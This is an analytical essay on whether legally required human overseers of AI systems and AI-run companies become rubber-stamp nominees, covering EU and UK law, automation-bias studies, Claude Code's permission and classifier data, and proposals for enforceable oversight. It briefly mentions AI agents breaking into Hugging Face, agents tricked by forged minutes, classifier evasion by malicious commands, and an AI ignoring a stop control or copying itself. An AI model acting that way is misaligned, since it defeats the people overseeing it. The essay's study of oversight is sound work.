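The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in an annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The annex does not list running a company. If Luna, the agent that stocked a San Francisco shop and recruited its staff, worked in Europe, the Act would probably treat it as high-risk when it chose whom to hire but not when it chose what to sell.

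The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes in its amended form, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

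Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also keep the system logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend the system if the deployer has reason to think that normal use creates a serious risk.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 places a duty on the overseer. A British director who signs without reading breaches a personal duty of care, but an overseer who does the same breaches neither article, although the employer may have chosen or trained that person badly. The articles also don't mention giving the overseer time, unless "support" includes it. The overseer's task is hard because Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements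 in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity among those requirements.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for the purposes listed in the annex and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards that companies could follow to comply. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, so companies still have no official standard for effective oversight.

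### When a human signature does not count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

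Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid the rule by paying somebody to press a button at the end. European regulators anticipated this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes their warning that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, repeats the guidelines' requirement that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the Dutch authority acknowledged in 2025, seven years after the GDPR took effect, that nobody had fully defined what makes human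 intervention meaningful. This uncertainty can be expensive, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

The EU's highest court went further in a case about a credit score. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

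In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the consumer had a low score. The judges reasoned that companies could get round Article 22 of the GDPR if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The credit agency would not have to give the customer an explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

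The SCHUFA ruling on automated decisions works roughly like the shadow-director rule in company law, since both look past the person who formally decides to the source that person habitually follows. The SCHUFA test is wider in one respect, because company law exempts professional advisers and the court made no similar exception for a score that deserves to be followed. The judges relied on the finding that low scores nearly always led to refusals, and did not examine how any loan officer worked. They left the German court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

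*Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, applied the court's reasoning to AI on the day of the ruling. If AI pre-sorts job applications, for example, its suggestions can count as decisions when they play a decisive role. The person who makes the final choice therefore needs expertise and "enough time" to question them. This is only a regulator's reading, but it requires enough time, which the AI Act does not.

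The UK has since written the regulators' idea into law. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK from 5 February 2026, changing a ban with exceptions into a general permission with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

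Draft criteria from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) say that a reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. The criteria apply to every decision about a person, so an organisation that spot-checks a sample has no human involvement in the rest. The people who built the system do not count as its reviewers.

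The new British law gives companies less reason to install a sham reviewer, because most may now let software make decisions as long as they provide the required safeguards. A company may still fail to provide them because it wrongly believes its staff make the decisions. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on evidence gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, concludes that many were probably making solely automated hiring decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), most of them thought the tools only supported their decisions. These employers had volunteered to talk to the regulator, so they were unlikely to be hiding anything and seem to have misjudged how much their recruiters were doing.

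### Forty-one policies and one assumption

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. Some banned solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the software, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them.

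Green also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame the reviewer when it goes wrong. He wanted agencies to show that the planned oversight works before they use an algorithm. Green wrote before chatbots came into wide use. His general conclusion has held up well, but it groups together several kinds of failure. A reviewer may be unable to recognise a mistake, may have no time to look for one, or may see it and lack the power to act. Training might help with the first problem but not with the other two.

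### Reviewers who cannot tell

Radiologists are about as well qualified as anyone to check a machine's work. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%.

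Qazi and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model in 2025. Their subjects were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult the model's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the other half.

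Article 26 and the British criteria both require training, and the 20 hours that doctors received in the trial is probably more than most overseers will get. But the trial was small. It also had no group of untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have prevented even worse results.

Explanations may not make an AI system easier to check, although legislators often hope they will. A fluent explanation of a wrong answer can be persuasive. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU's own institutions, warned that an explanation may not help an operator notice that a system is unsuited to a particular situation, and may even increase overreliance.

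### Reviewers who have no time

In March 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported how the health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. Its software compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered appropriate for it, and sent any mismatches to a company doctor to sign. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken about 25,000 hours. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit a batch of 50.

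Cigna replied that the software did simple matching and was not AI, and that no patient went without care, since the reviews took place after treatment. Both points may be correct, but patients could still have to pay the bill. The doctors had the training to spot an unjustified refusal and the authority to reverse it, but they could not have used either in 1.2 seconds, and the insurer saved money by not giving them longer.

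The most detailed figures on current AI agents come from Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code. The agent can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and for most of its history it asked permission before taking actions that might do damage. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests.

An approval rate of 97% does not prove that a user is careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, so the rate cannot distinguish a diligent user from one who clicks without reading. Planting a dangerous request and seeing who stops it would show the difference.

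Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request from an AI, using 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research firm. The testers worked on coding tasks in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier judges each action, and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reported the totals and the cases where the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the remaining figures come from subtraction.

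| | Tester approved | Tester refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If a tester had reviewed every command alongside the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

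The testers' refusal rate also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Lack of skill probably explains some of the early failures, but it is unlikely to explain the decline. After seeing many harmless requests, people had come to expect another one.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was about to replace human approval with its own classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if something broke, so real users may be more alert. But Anthropic's data on real users do not suggest that they value the task. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that approved certain commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let nearly anything through. A quarter of interactive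 sessions began with permission checks switched off.

These users gave up oversight voluntarily, even though it protected their own files. A person whom a company is required to have as an overseer would often be protecting strangers, and would then have less reason to keep reading.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. The agent now contacts the user mainly when it needs a decision, or when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with malicious commands, and even after improvements it missed 7% of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

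### Reviewers who have no power

Some overseers have authority on paper that they can't use. In an example from the EDPS report, advisers had the right to override a system's classifications. According to Simmons & Simmons's summary, heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from doing so. More time would have solved only part of the problem, because managers could still have discouraged overrides.

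Refusing can also take more work than approving. Beck and colleagues, in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), gave 2,784 people AI-generated labels to check. When participants had to correct any label they rejected, they became less engaged and accepted more wrong labels. A correction is more useful than a bare rejection, but requiring one meant extra work only for participants who reported an error. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably.

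An overseer with little control may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Many accounts stressed the pilots' mistakes, while Elish drew attention to the automation that had left them so little practice.

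A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits the idea less well. An Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

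The operator was partly to blame, because she had been streaming a television programme on her phone and could have braked if she had been watching the road. But Uber had designed a job in which a person had almost nothing to do for hours and then had to react within seconds. Federal safety investigators criticised the company's safety culture as well as her inattention, but only she was convicted.

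### When people caught the mistakes

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gives each report a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made it miscalculate some scores, and the staff did not know. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

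These workers differed from Anthropic's testers in several ways. They could use information from the caller and the family's records to form a view of the case before relying on the score. Each decision was a substantial part of their job. Overriding the score was harder because it required a supervisor's approval, but there was a known way to do it. The researchers studied what happened after a real fault and did not assign scores at random, so they could not separate the effects of these conditions.

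Breast screening is a larger success. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, reported by Hernström and colleagues in 2025, AI sorted X-rays by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. This method found 29% more cancers than the usual one, in which two radiologists read every X-ray without AI, with 44% fewer readings and about the same rate of false alarms.

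The Swedish trial does not contradict the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The trial measured how well radiologists and AI did together in ordinary screening, where the software was usually right, while the experiment measured what radiologists did when it was wrong. The trial also had no group in which AI worked alone, so it is good evidence that AI can help doctors but much weaker evidence that doctors can correct AI.

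Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice about as readily as bad. The hotline staff, who had their own sources of information, seem to fit the first case. Anthropic's testers clearly did not, since they caught very little that the classifier missed.

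This is awkward for a law that requires a human overseer for every task, because AI systems are improving and people outperform them on fewer and fewer tasks. But some of what an overseer contributes does not depend on skill. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual actions. Many of the rejected plans may contain no mistakes. Users review a plan once, before the work starts, and decide whether it is what they want, which they know better than the agent does.

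## Would the required human in an AI-run company become a nominee?

People who oversee AI approve most of what it proposes, even though few of them took the job just to lend their names. An AI-run company might hire its required human purely to satisfy the law, which is how many nominee directors got their posts. The argument that a similar trade would grow up around AI has five steps:

1. The law requires an AI-run company to have a human in a particular post.
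2. A human who really supervises the system is expensive, and one who only signs is cheap.
3. Officials, customers and creditors can find out who holds the post, but not how much that person does.
4. Courts and regulators rarely punish people for only signing.
5. Companies that do not want supervision therefore hire the cheap human, and agents compete to supply one.

Evidence from the nominee trade supports most of this. Mossack Fonseca charged $150 a year for directors, and any real person can pass the identity checks. But the conclusion depends on how many owners do not want supervision. Suppose an AI agent runs a bakery and orders ten times too much flour. The owner has to pay for it, so they will probably watch the agent whether or not a law requires it. Owners have less reason to supervise if their customers or creditors would bear the losses, or if they have hundreds of small companies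 and expect some to fail.

At least one firm, Achra, already sells directors for AI agents. Its *AgentOps* offers to set up a Swiss association, an Estonian company or a Wyoming LLC for an agent, and to provide a director if the customer has none. The director can be a human or a legal person, and "binds itself to follow AI recommendations" or votes according to the system's outputs. The nominee in the Vanuatu agency's contract made nearly the same promise to the beneficial owners. A British director who signed that contract would probably breach the duty to exercise independent judgement.

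Unlike the Vanuatu agency, Achra does not offer to hide anyone. It also limits the agent to agreed parameters and sells software that checks the agent's actions against AI laws. The offer does not include a customer count, so it shows only that one firm expects demand for such directors.

### When signing is cheaper than reading

A simple model shows when a signer who cares only about money would skip the work. Its figures are invented for illustration. Let *c* be the yearly cost of reviewing one company's affairs properly, *p* the chance each year that a signer who skips the review suffers a penalty, *L* the personal loss if that happens, and *i* the share of the loss that somebody else covers, through an indemnity or insurance. The signer skips the review when

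*c* > *p*(1 − *i*)*L*

If the review costs £1,000, the chance of a penalty is 0.1%, the loss is £200,000 and an indemnity covers half, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.5 × £200,000 = £100 a year, so signing unread is much cheaper. If the chance rises to 1% and there is no indemnity, the expected loss is £2,000 and reviewing is cheaper. Neither change is enough alone. A 1% chance with the indemnity gives an expected loss of £1,000, the same as the cost of the review, and a 0.1% chance without the indemnity gives only £200.

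A 0.1% chance is not absurdly low. Britain disqualified about one director for every 2,100 companies in 2013, or roughly 0.05%, though that figure covers all kinds of directors and misconduct.

On the same figures, a signer who does the review must charge at least £1,000, while one who skips it breaks even at £100, and both provide the same entry in the register. In the stricter case, the careless signer needs £2,000 to cover the risk and the careful signer still needs £1,000, so a client who only wants to satisfy the law would save money by hiring the careful signer.

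Signing for many companies makes carelessness more attractive, because a person can lose a house or a career only once. If someone signs for 1,000 companies, and each carries an independent 0.1% chance of a penalty in a year, the chance of at least one penalty is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the first penalty costs £200,000 and ends the business, and an indemnity covers half, the expected loss is about £63,000, or £63 per company. Fees of £300 per company would bring in £300,000, while reviewing every company would cost £1 million.

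Real signers are less calculating than the model assumes. Some have a conscience, and others fear prison, which no indemnity can cover. Review also leaves some risk of a penalty. The model explains who enters the trade better than it predicts what any one director will do.

### How AI changes the sum

| Term | Encourages signing unread | Encourages real review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review, *c* | More decisions, made faster | Software can check routine actions |
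| Chance of a penalty, *p* | Many crimes require intent | Logs record who approved what, and when |
| Share covered, *i* | Firms sell cover along with the director | Insurers exclude AI risks |
| Personal loss, *L* | The signer may own little, or be a company | A human can go to prison |

Review will probably cost more. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a year and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the work takes 83 hours and costs £2,500 at £30 an hour. Many decisions would need longer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe what an overseer has to follow, including the agent's plan, the tools it picks and its exchanges with other programs. Some of this changes or disappears before anyone can read it. They also argue that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to check it, so review may become harder the longer someone does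 the job.

Software can reduce the cost of supervision. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than its paid human testers did, so a required human might sensibly buy a similar checker and read its alerts. A court would then have to decide whether reading alerts counted as supervision.

The chance of a penalty could rise or fall. In the United States, people who fail to supervise an agent that harms someone can be liable for negligent supervision, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains. Europe's liability rules are weaker for now. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in February 2025, and argues that until late 2027 only private contracts will determine whether a human fallback is real. The parties to those contracts have little reason to protect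 third parties.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new rules on defective products. The rules let a court presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes proof too difficult. This should help victims of faulty AI, but their claims would be against the manufacturer, so the signer's own risk may not change much.

Achra offers insurance vehicles for agent operators, which could raise the share of a loss that somebody else pays. But PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports that commercial insurers have responded to AI by adding exclusions and raising premiums on policies that protect directors, which may leave executives exposed. An indemnity from the AI-run company is worth only what the company owns, which is nothing if the AI system has just lost all the company's money. A signer who understood this would ask for a higher fee or do the review.

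How much a director can personally lose depends mainly on who takes the post. Somebody with only £5,000 can lose no more than that in a civil suit, and so can sign for a lower fee than a person with a house. Achra also accepts a legal person as the director, which can be a company with no assets. Price competition therefore favours the signers who are least useful to sue.

Review seems likely to take more effort and the signer's loss to fall, while the other two terms are uncertain. The required humans would therefore have about as much reason as nominee directors had to sign documents without reading them.

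### A hidden client and a known owner

Clients often hire nominees to hide their identities, whereas a business that uses an AI agent may have its name on the website. A victim can then sue the business without suing the signer. Petrin's *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) describes harm for which no person or company can be held legally responsible as "possible but likely rare", because most harm can be traced to a company's failures in designing, testing, deploying or supervising a system. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reads a California statute as rejecting the idea that an AI system's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability.

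This difference is real, but a director can be nominal without a hidden client. Magnus Peterson's role in the Weavering fund was public, and the investors behind a doctor-owned clinic are often well known. Both wanted to meet a legal requirement without sharing power, and an AI company's owner may want the same.

A known owner may also be out of reach. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) warn in *How to Count AIs* that the humans behind AI agents may live abroad, be unable to pay a judgment or have political protection. Some agents may be hard to trace to anyone. According to the newsletter AI Frontiers, the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face eventually turned out to be OpenAI's, but an attacker who hid their tracks, or an AI system with no human behind it, could be much harder to identify.

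### Software keeps records

A nominee's client can give orders by telephone and leave no trace, but an AI agent works through computers that can log each step and block anything outside its permissions. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software engineering may control AI agents more firmly than the law controls human ones. Arbel and colleagues propose a company built around such controls, the "A-corp", with AI managers and publicly named human owners. One program might be allowed to view the accounts but not to spend, and another to make purchases of up to $100. Each of the company's actions would carry a digital signature, so an investigator could trace a suspicious purchase back to the owner.

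Records are AI's largest advantage in this comparison, but they help most after something has gone wrong. The Weavering directors missed a vital note in a report of a few pages, and a log with a million entries would be harder to read. Some records are also poor evidence. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls an agent's explanation of its own behaviour a "post-hoc mirage", and would accept only records that the surrounding computer systems make as events happen.

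Owners may not want a full log either. Delaware is considering a new type of AI-managed company that would have to keep one. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, asks whether the log might be used as evidence to strip the owner of limited liability. An owner who foresees this will be tempted to record as little as the law allows.

Still, a log can record the overseer's actions as well as the AI's. A nominee can claim to have read a contract before signing it, and a prosecutor may struggle to prove otherwise. An overseer couldn't credibly make that claim if the log showed 600 approvals in ten minutes. The log would therefore make a penalty for signing without reading more likely, provided that somebody obtains it.

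### Willing people who cannot keep up

A nominee agrees in advance to do nothing, but an overseer may start in good faith and fail because there is too much to read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, so each routine request leaves less attention for a dangerous one. This result comes from modelling, not from a study of people, though it fits the decline Anthropic saw in its testers. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the outcome "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. This can happen without anyone planning it.

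The difference matters because a court can deter a nominee, whose neglect is a business decision, but penalties cannot make an overloaded person do more than is possible. If proper review would take 3,000 hours a year, someone who works 2,000 cannot finish it, whatever the penalty. They can still resign, and the most careful people will probably go first because they know how much they are missing. The company can then replace them with someone who minds less, and after a few such replacements it might have a nominee without intending to.

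Nobody has measured whether this happens. A company that loses money when its AI system makes mistakes would do better to reduce the overseer's workload, but a company that saves money when the reviewer hurries, as Cigna did, has less reason to do so.

### Someone to sue

Perhaps the law needs a human only to take responsibility. When The New York Times wanted ideas for new jobs that AI would create, the business professor Ethan Mollick suggested "sin eater", a person who bears the legal culpability that an AI system cannot. In replies collected in jmason.ie's *The new position of “sin eater”* (2025), someone pointed out that the job used to be called "straw director".

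If the aim is to compensate victims, a guarantor who reads nothing may be good enough, just as a bank can guarantee a builder's contract without doing any of the building. But a hired individual makes a poor guarantor, since a signer with £200,000 could cover only a tenth of a £2 million loss. Money set aside in advance would protect victims better.

Under Delaware's proposal, the AI company would have no human manager (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*). Its single member, a person or another company, would have to keep it adequately capitalised, and would lose limited liability for failing to do so or for using the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. The company would have to tell its trading partners that it was part of a test, officials could suspend it, and the programme would end after 30 months.

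The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that one of the plan's two authors would help to run it and the other heads the firm building it. But an auditor can at least check whether the member's duty has been met. Whether that duty protects anyone will depend on how much capital counts as adequate.

The required human may be the wrong person to punish. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer could become a "liability sponge" for failures that nobody in that position could realistically prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) makes a similar point about pilots and other operators. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists the "human in the loop" among the ways AI providers shift liability to users and contractors.

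Arbel and colleagues add that punishing a human does not deter harm that the person could not practicably have prevented. But someone who signs for a living could have turned down the post, even if they could not have stopped the AI system. Singapore's chief justice reasoned similarly about Zheng Jia, the accountant with 384 companies. Penalties might therefore keep people out of posts they cannot fill properly, even if they do not improve the work of those already in them.

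### Where AI could be worse

Every nominee in the leaked files and court cases was presumably working for some human, even if investigators never found out who it was. An AI-run company might have no human behind its nominee. ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), also by Knobel, imagines someone who asks an AI agent to design the most appealing shoe possible. The agent sets up a company to test its design by selling shoes. If the country requires somebody to open the company in person, the agent could hire a nominee online. The nominee would meet the legal requirement, but could not lead an investigator to a criminal, because there would be none.

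Knobel suggested identifying a company's beneficial owner by looking for whoever receives the money, and Colombia's definition already considers the right to dividends. This approach would find nobody if the AI agent spent the profits on more computing power. Courts could seize the company's assets but, as LoPucki warned, would have nobody to imprison.

An AI-run company can also produce far more to read. If each of Sarah Petre-Mears's 1,200 companies had produced ten documents a year, she would have had 12,000 to read. An agent that takes one action a minute would pass that number in nine days. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that a person who must approve every decision begins to rubber-stamp them when there are too many, while one who reviews only overall performance finds out late about harm to any particular customer.

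Finally, forming a company has become very easy. *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026) advertises a service from Meow, a business banking company, through which an agent can help its operator form an American LLC and open a bank account in about 15 minutes. Crawford recommends a separate company for each agent, to keep the accounts clean and to ensure that a faulty or hijacked agent can reach only its own company's money. These reasons are sensible, and owners of several brands have long kept a separate company for each. Meow also checks the beneficial owner's identity, so the owner is not anonymous to the bank.

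Giving each AI agent its own company may leave the people who deal with it worse off. Suppose an operator has 200 agents and $1 million. If one company holds all the money, a customer who loses $50,000 can recover the full amount. If each agent has its own company with $5,000, the customer may recover only that much. If the companies were British, one verified person could legally be the required director of all 200.

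Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage agents from setting up large numbers of companies, and observe that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. Services like Meow's make registration almost effortless, which weakens the argument about fees. A capital requirement would still work, because an operator cannot put the same $5,000 into 200 companies.

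### Would AI directors be better than captured humans?

Some legal writers would solve the problem by letting the AI system be the director. Resnick's *The Independence Illusion* defends Zhaoyi Li's proposal to seat AI systems as independent directors with votes. Human directors owe their seats to the managers they are supposed to monitor, and many belong to the same social circles. When the payments company Block paid $300 million for a struggling music service that belonged to a friend of its chief executive, a court called the deal "by all accounts, a terrible business decision" but dismissed the shareholders' claim. Resnick argues that an AI director would have no such friendships and that engineers could test and correct it.

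Resnick may well be right about the quality of decisions, particularly if the alternative is a board like Weavering's. Resnick accepts that AI systems have biases but argues that they need only be better than human directors. However, the managers would probably also choose the AI director, pay its supplier and approve its updates. An engineer who can patch the system to remove a bias can also patch it to favor the chief executive's friends. An AI director could also be fairly easy to deceive, since the Wall Street Journal's vending machine agents gave up their profits after seeing forged board minutes.

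An AI director would also have nothing to lose. Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* argues that appointing one would create a "vacuum" in accountability, because the officer nominally responsible could not have the state of mind that Indian criminal law requires. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture fund gave a program, VITAL, a seat on its board, and its managing partner said the fund would not invest without the program's approval. The article suggests that in a similar Indian case, the people who configured the system or habitually deferred to it could be liable under India's equivalent of the shadow-director rule.

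### What the company would lose

The required human will probably not make an AI-run company's everyday decisions, even if that person is honest and hard-working, because the owner chose an AI system to make them. A law that expects the human to judge each one will mostly produce signatures that falsely attest to that judgement. Little is lost where the system decides better than a person would, but more is lost if nobody considers what the company should be doing. That question comes up much less often than everyday decisions do, and people's answers to it still matter.

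The nominee comparison is strongest on knowledge of the business. A cheap signer lacks this knowledge, even if the owner is not hidden, and neither insurance nor capital can replace it. Logs let an overseer find out more about an AI-run company than most nominees could about theirs, but the model suggests that few will look unless the likely penalty exceeds the cost of looking.

The value of a human who answers for the company depends on who else a court can reach. If a known and solvent business operates the AI system, the required human adds little to a victim's chances of compensation. If the operator has vanished or never existed, that person may be the only one a court can find, but will often have few assets and little idea of what went wrong.

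Crimes that require intent would be hard to prosecute in either case. Petrin suggests that AI may eventually push the law towards holding the company itself responsible, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal part. If that happens, the main remaining reason to require a human will be to ensure that somebody knows what the company is doing, which nominees have been paid not to know.

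## What would keep the required human from being only a name?

If the law requires an AI-run company to have a human so that somebody knows what the company is doing, the law has to give that person duties and check that they carry them out. Some proposals attempt this, while others give up on supervision and try to make sure that a victim can find a person to hold responsible, or at least some money for compensation.

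### A post one person can fill

Knobel proposes the least demanding version in ACAMS Today. Every company would have at least one human who stays liable for it, and countries could require that person to be a local resident. Knobel would suspend online company formation until officials can tell a real applicant from an AI-generated video. In the meantime, the person would appear at a police station or bank, and again whenever the company changed owners, because an AI agent could otherwise buy a ready-made company. A licensed professional might also have to confirm that the human exists, since professionals "have something to lose".

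These checks would stop an AI system from inventing a director, but not from hiring one, as Knobel accepts. A licence is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the two accountants who went to prison in Singapore signed even though they could lose their profession. An EU directive requires member states to allow online formation of at least their private limited companies, so suspending it there would need new legislation.

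To get supervision, a law would have to define the overseer's work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, advises organisations to specify overseers' concrete tasks and whether they work alone or in teams. In an AI-run shop, the overseer might have to read every contract above £5,000, compare the accounts with the bank statements each month, and approve any change to the agent's instructions. A court could determine whether she compared the March statements much more easily than whether she "supervised". British senior managers already sign statements of their responsibilities. But an owner who drafts the list of tasks will be tempted to keep it short, so a regulator would need to set a minimum.

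The limits on directorships in Ireland and India count posts, although one company can need 50 times as much attention as another. The EU instead limits working time for airport security staff, who may inspect X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a stretch, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. The paper adds that little is known about how performance changes over time, so 20 minutes may be the wrong limit, but the rule at least accounts for inspectors' limited attention. A law could likewise limit an overseer's posts by the total hours that the companies' written tasks require. Someone independent would have to estimate the hours, because the owner pays for them.

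The overseer also needs the power to act while the system is running. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, and that tests before launch cannot cover every sequence of actions it might take. This power includes a stop control and the authority to freeze the company's bank accounts. A freeze would work even if the AI system ignored the stop control or had copied itself elsewhere. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts, so some already treat an agent's access differently from a person's.

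An overseer could misuse a freeze by threatening one during a pay dispute. A law could exempt wages and let the freeze lapse after a few days unless a court extended it. The greater danger is probably that an overseer who depends on the owner's fee will hesitate to stop the business. If the owner can also dismiss her without notice, she is about as free to use the power as a nominee director is to refuse a signature when the owner already holds his undated resignation letter. Requiring the owner to give the registrar notice and reasons before replacing an overseer would help, but the owner could still choose someone timid in the first place.

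### Planting errors to see who notices

The obvious evidence that an overseer is doing the work is a record of it. The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to log each occasion when a reviewer overrides an AI system, with the reasons, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. A log can reveal that someone is approving everything in a rush, but it is less useful for catching someone who leaves each page open for a plausible two minutes while doing something else.

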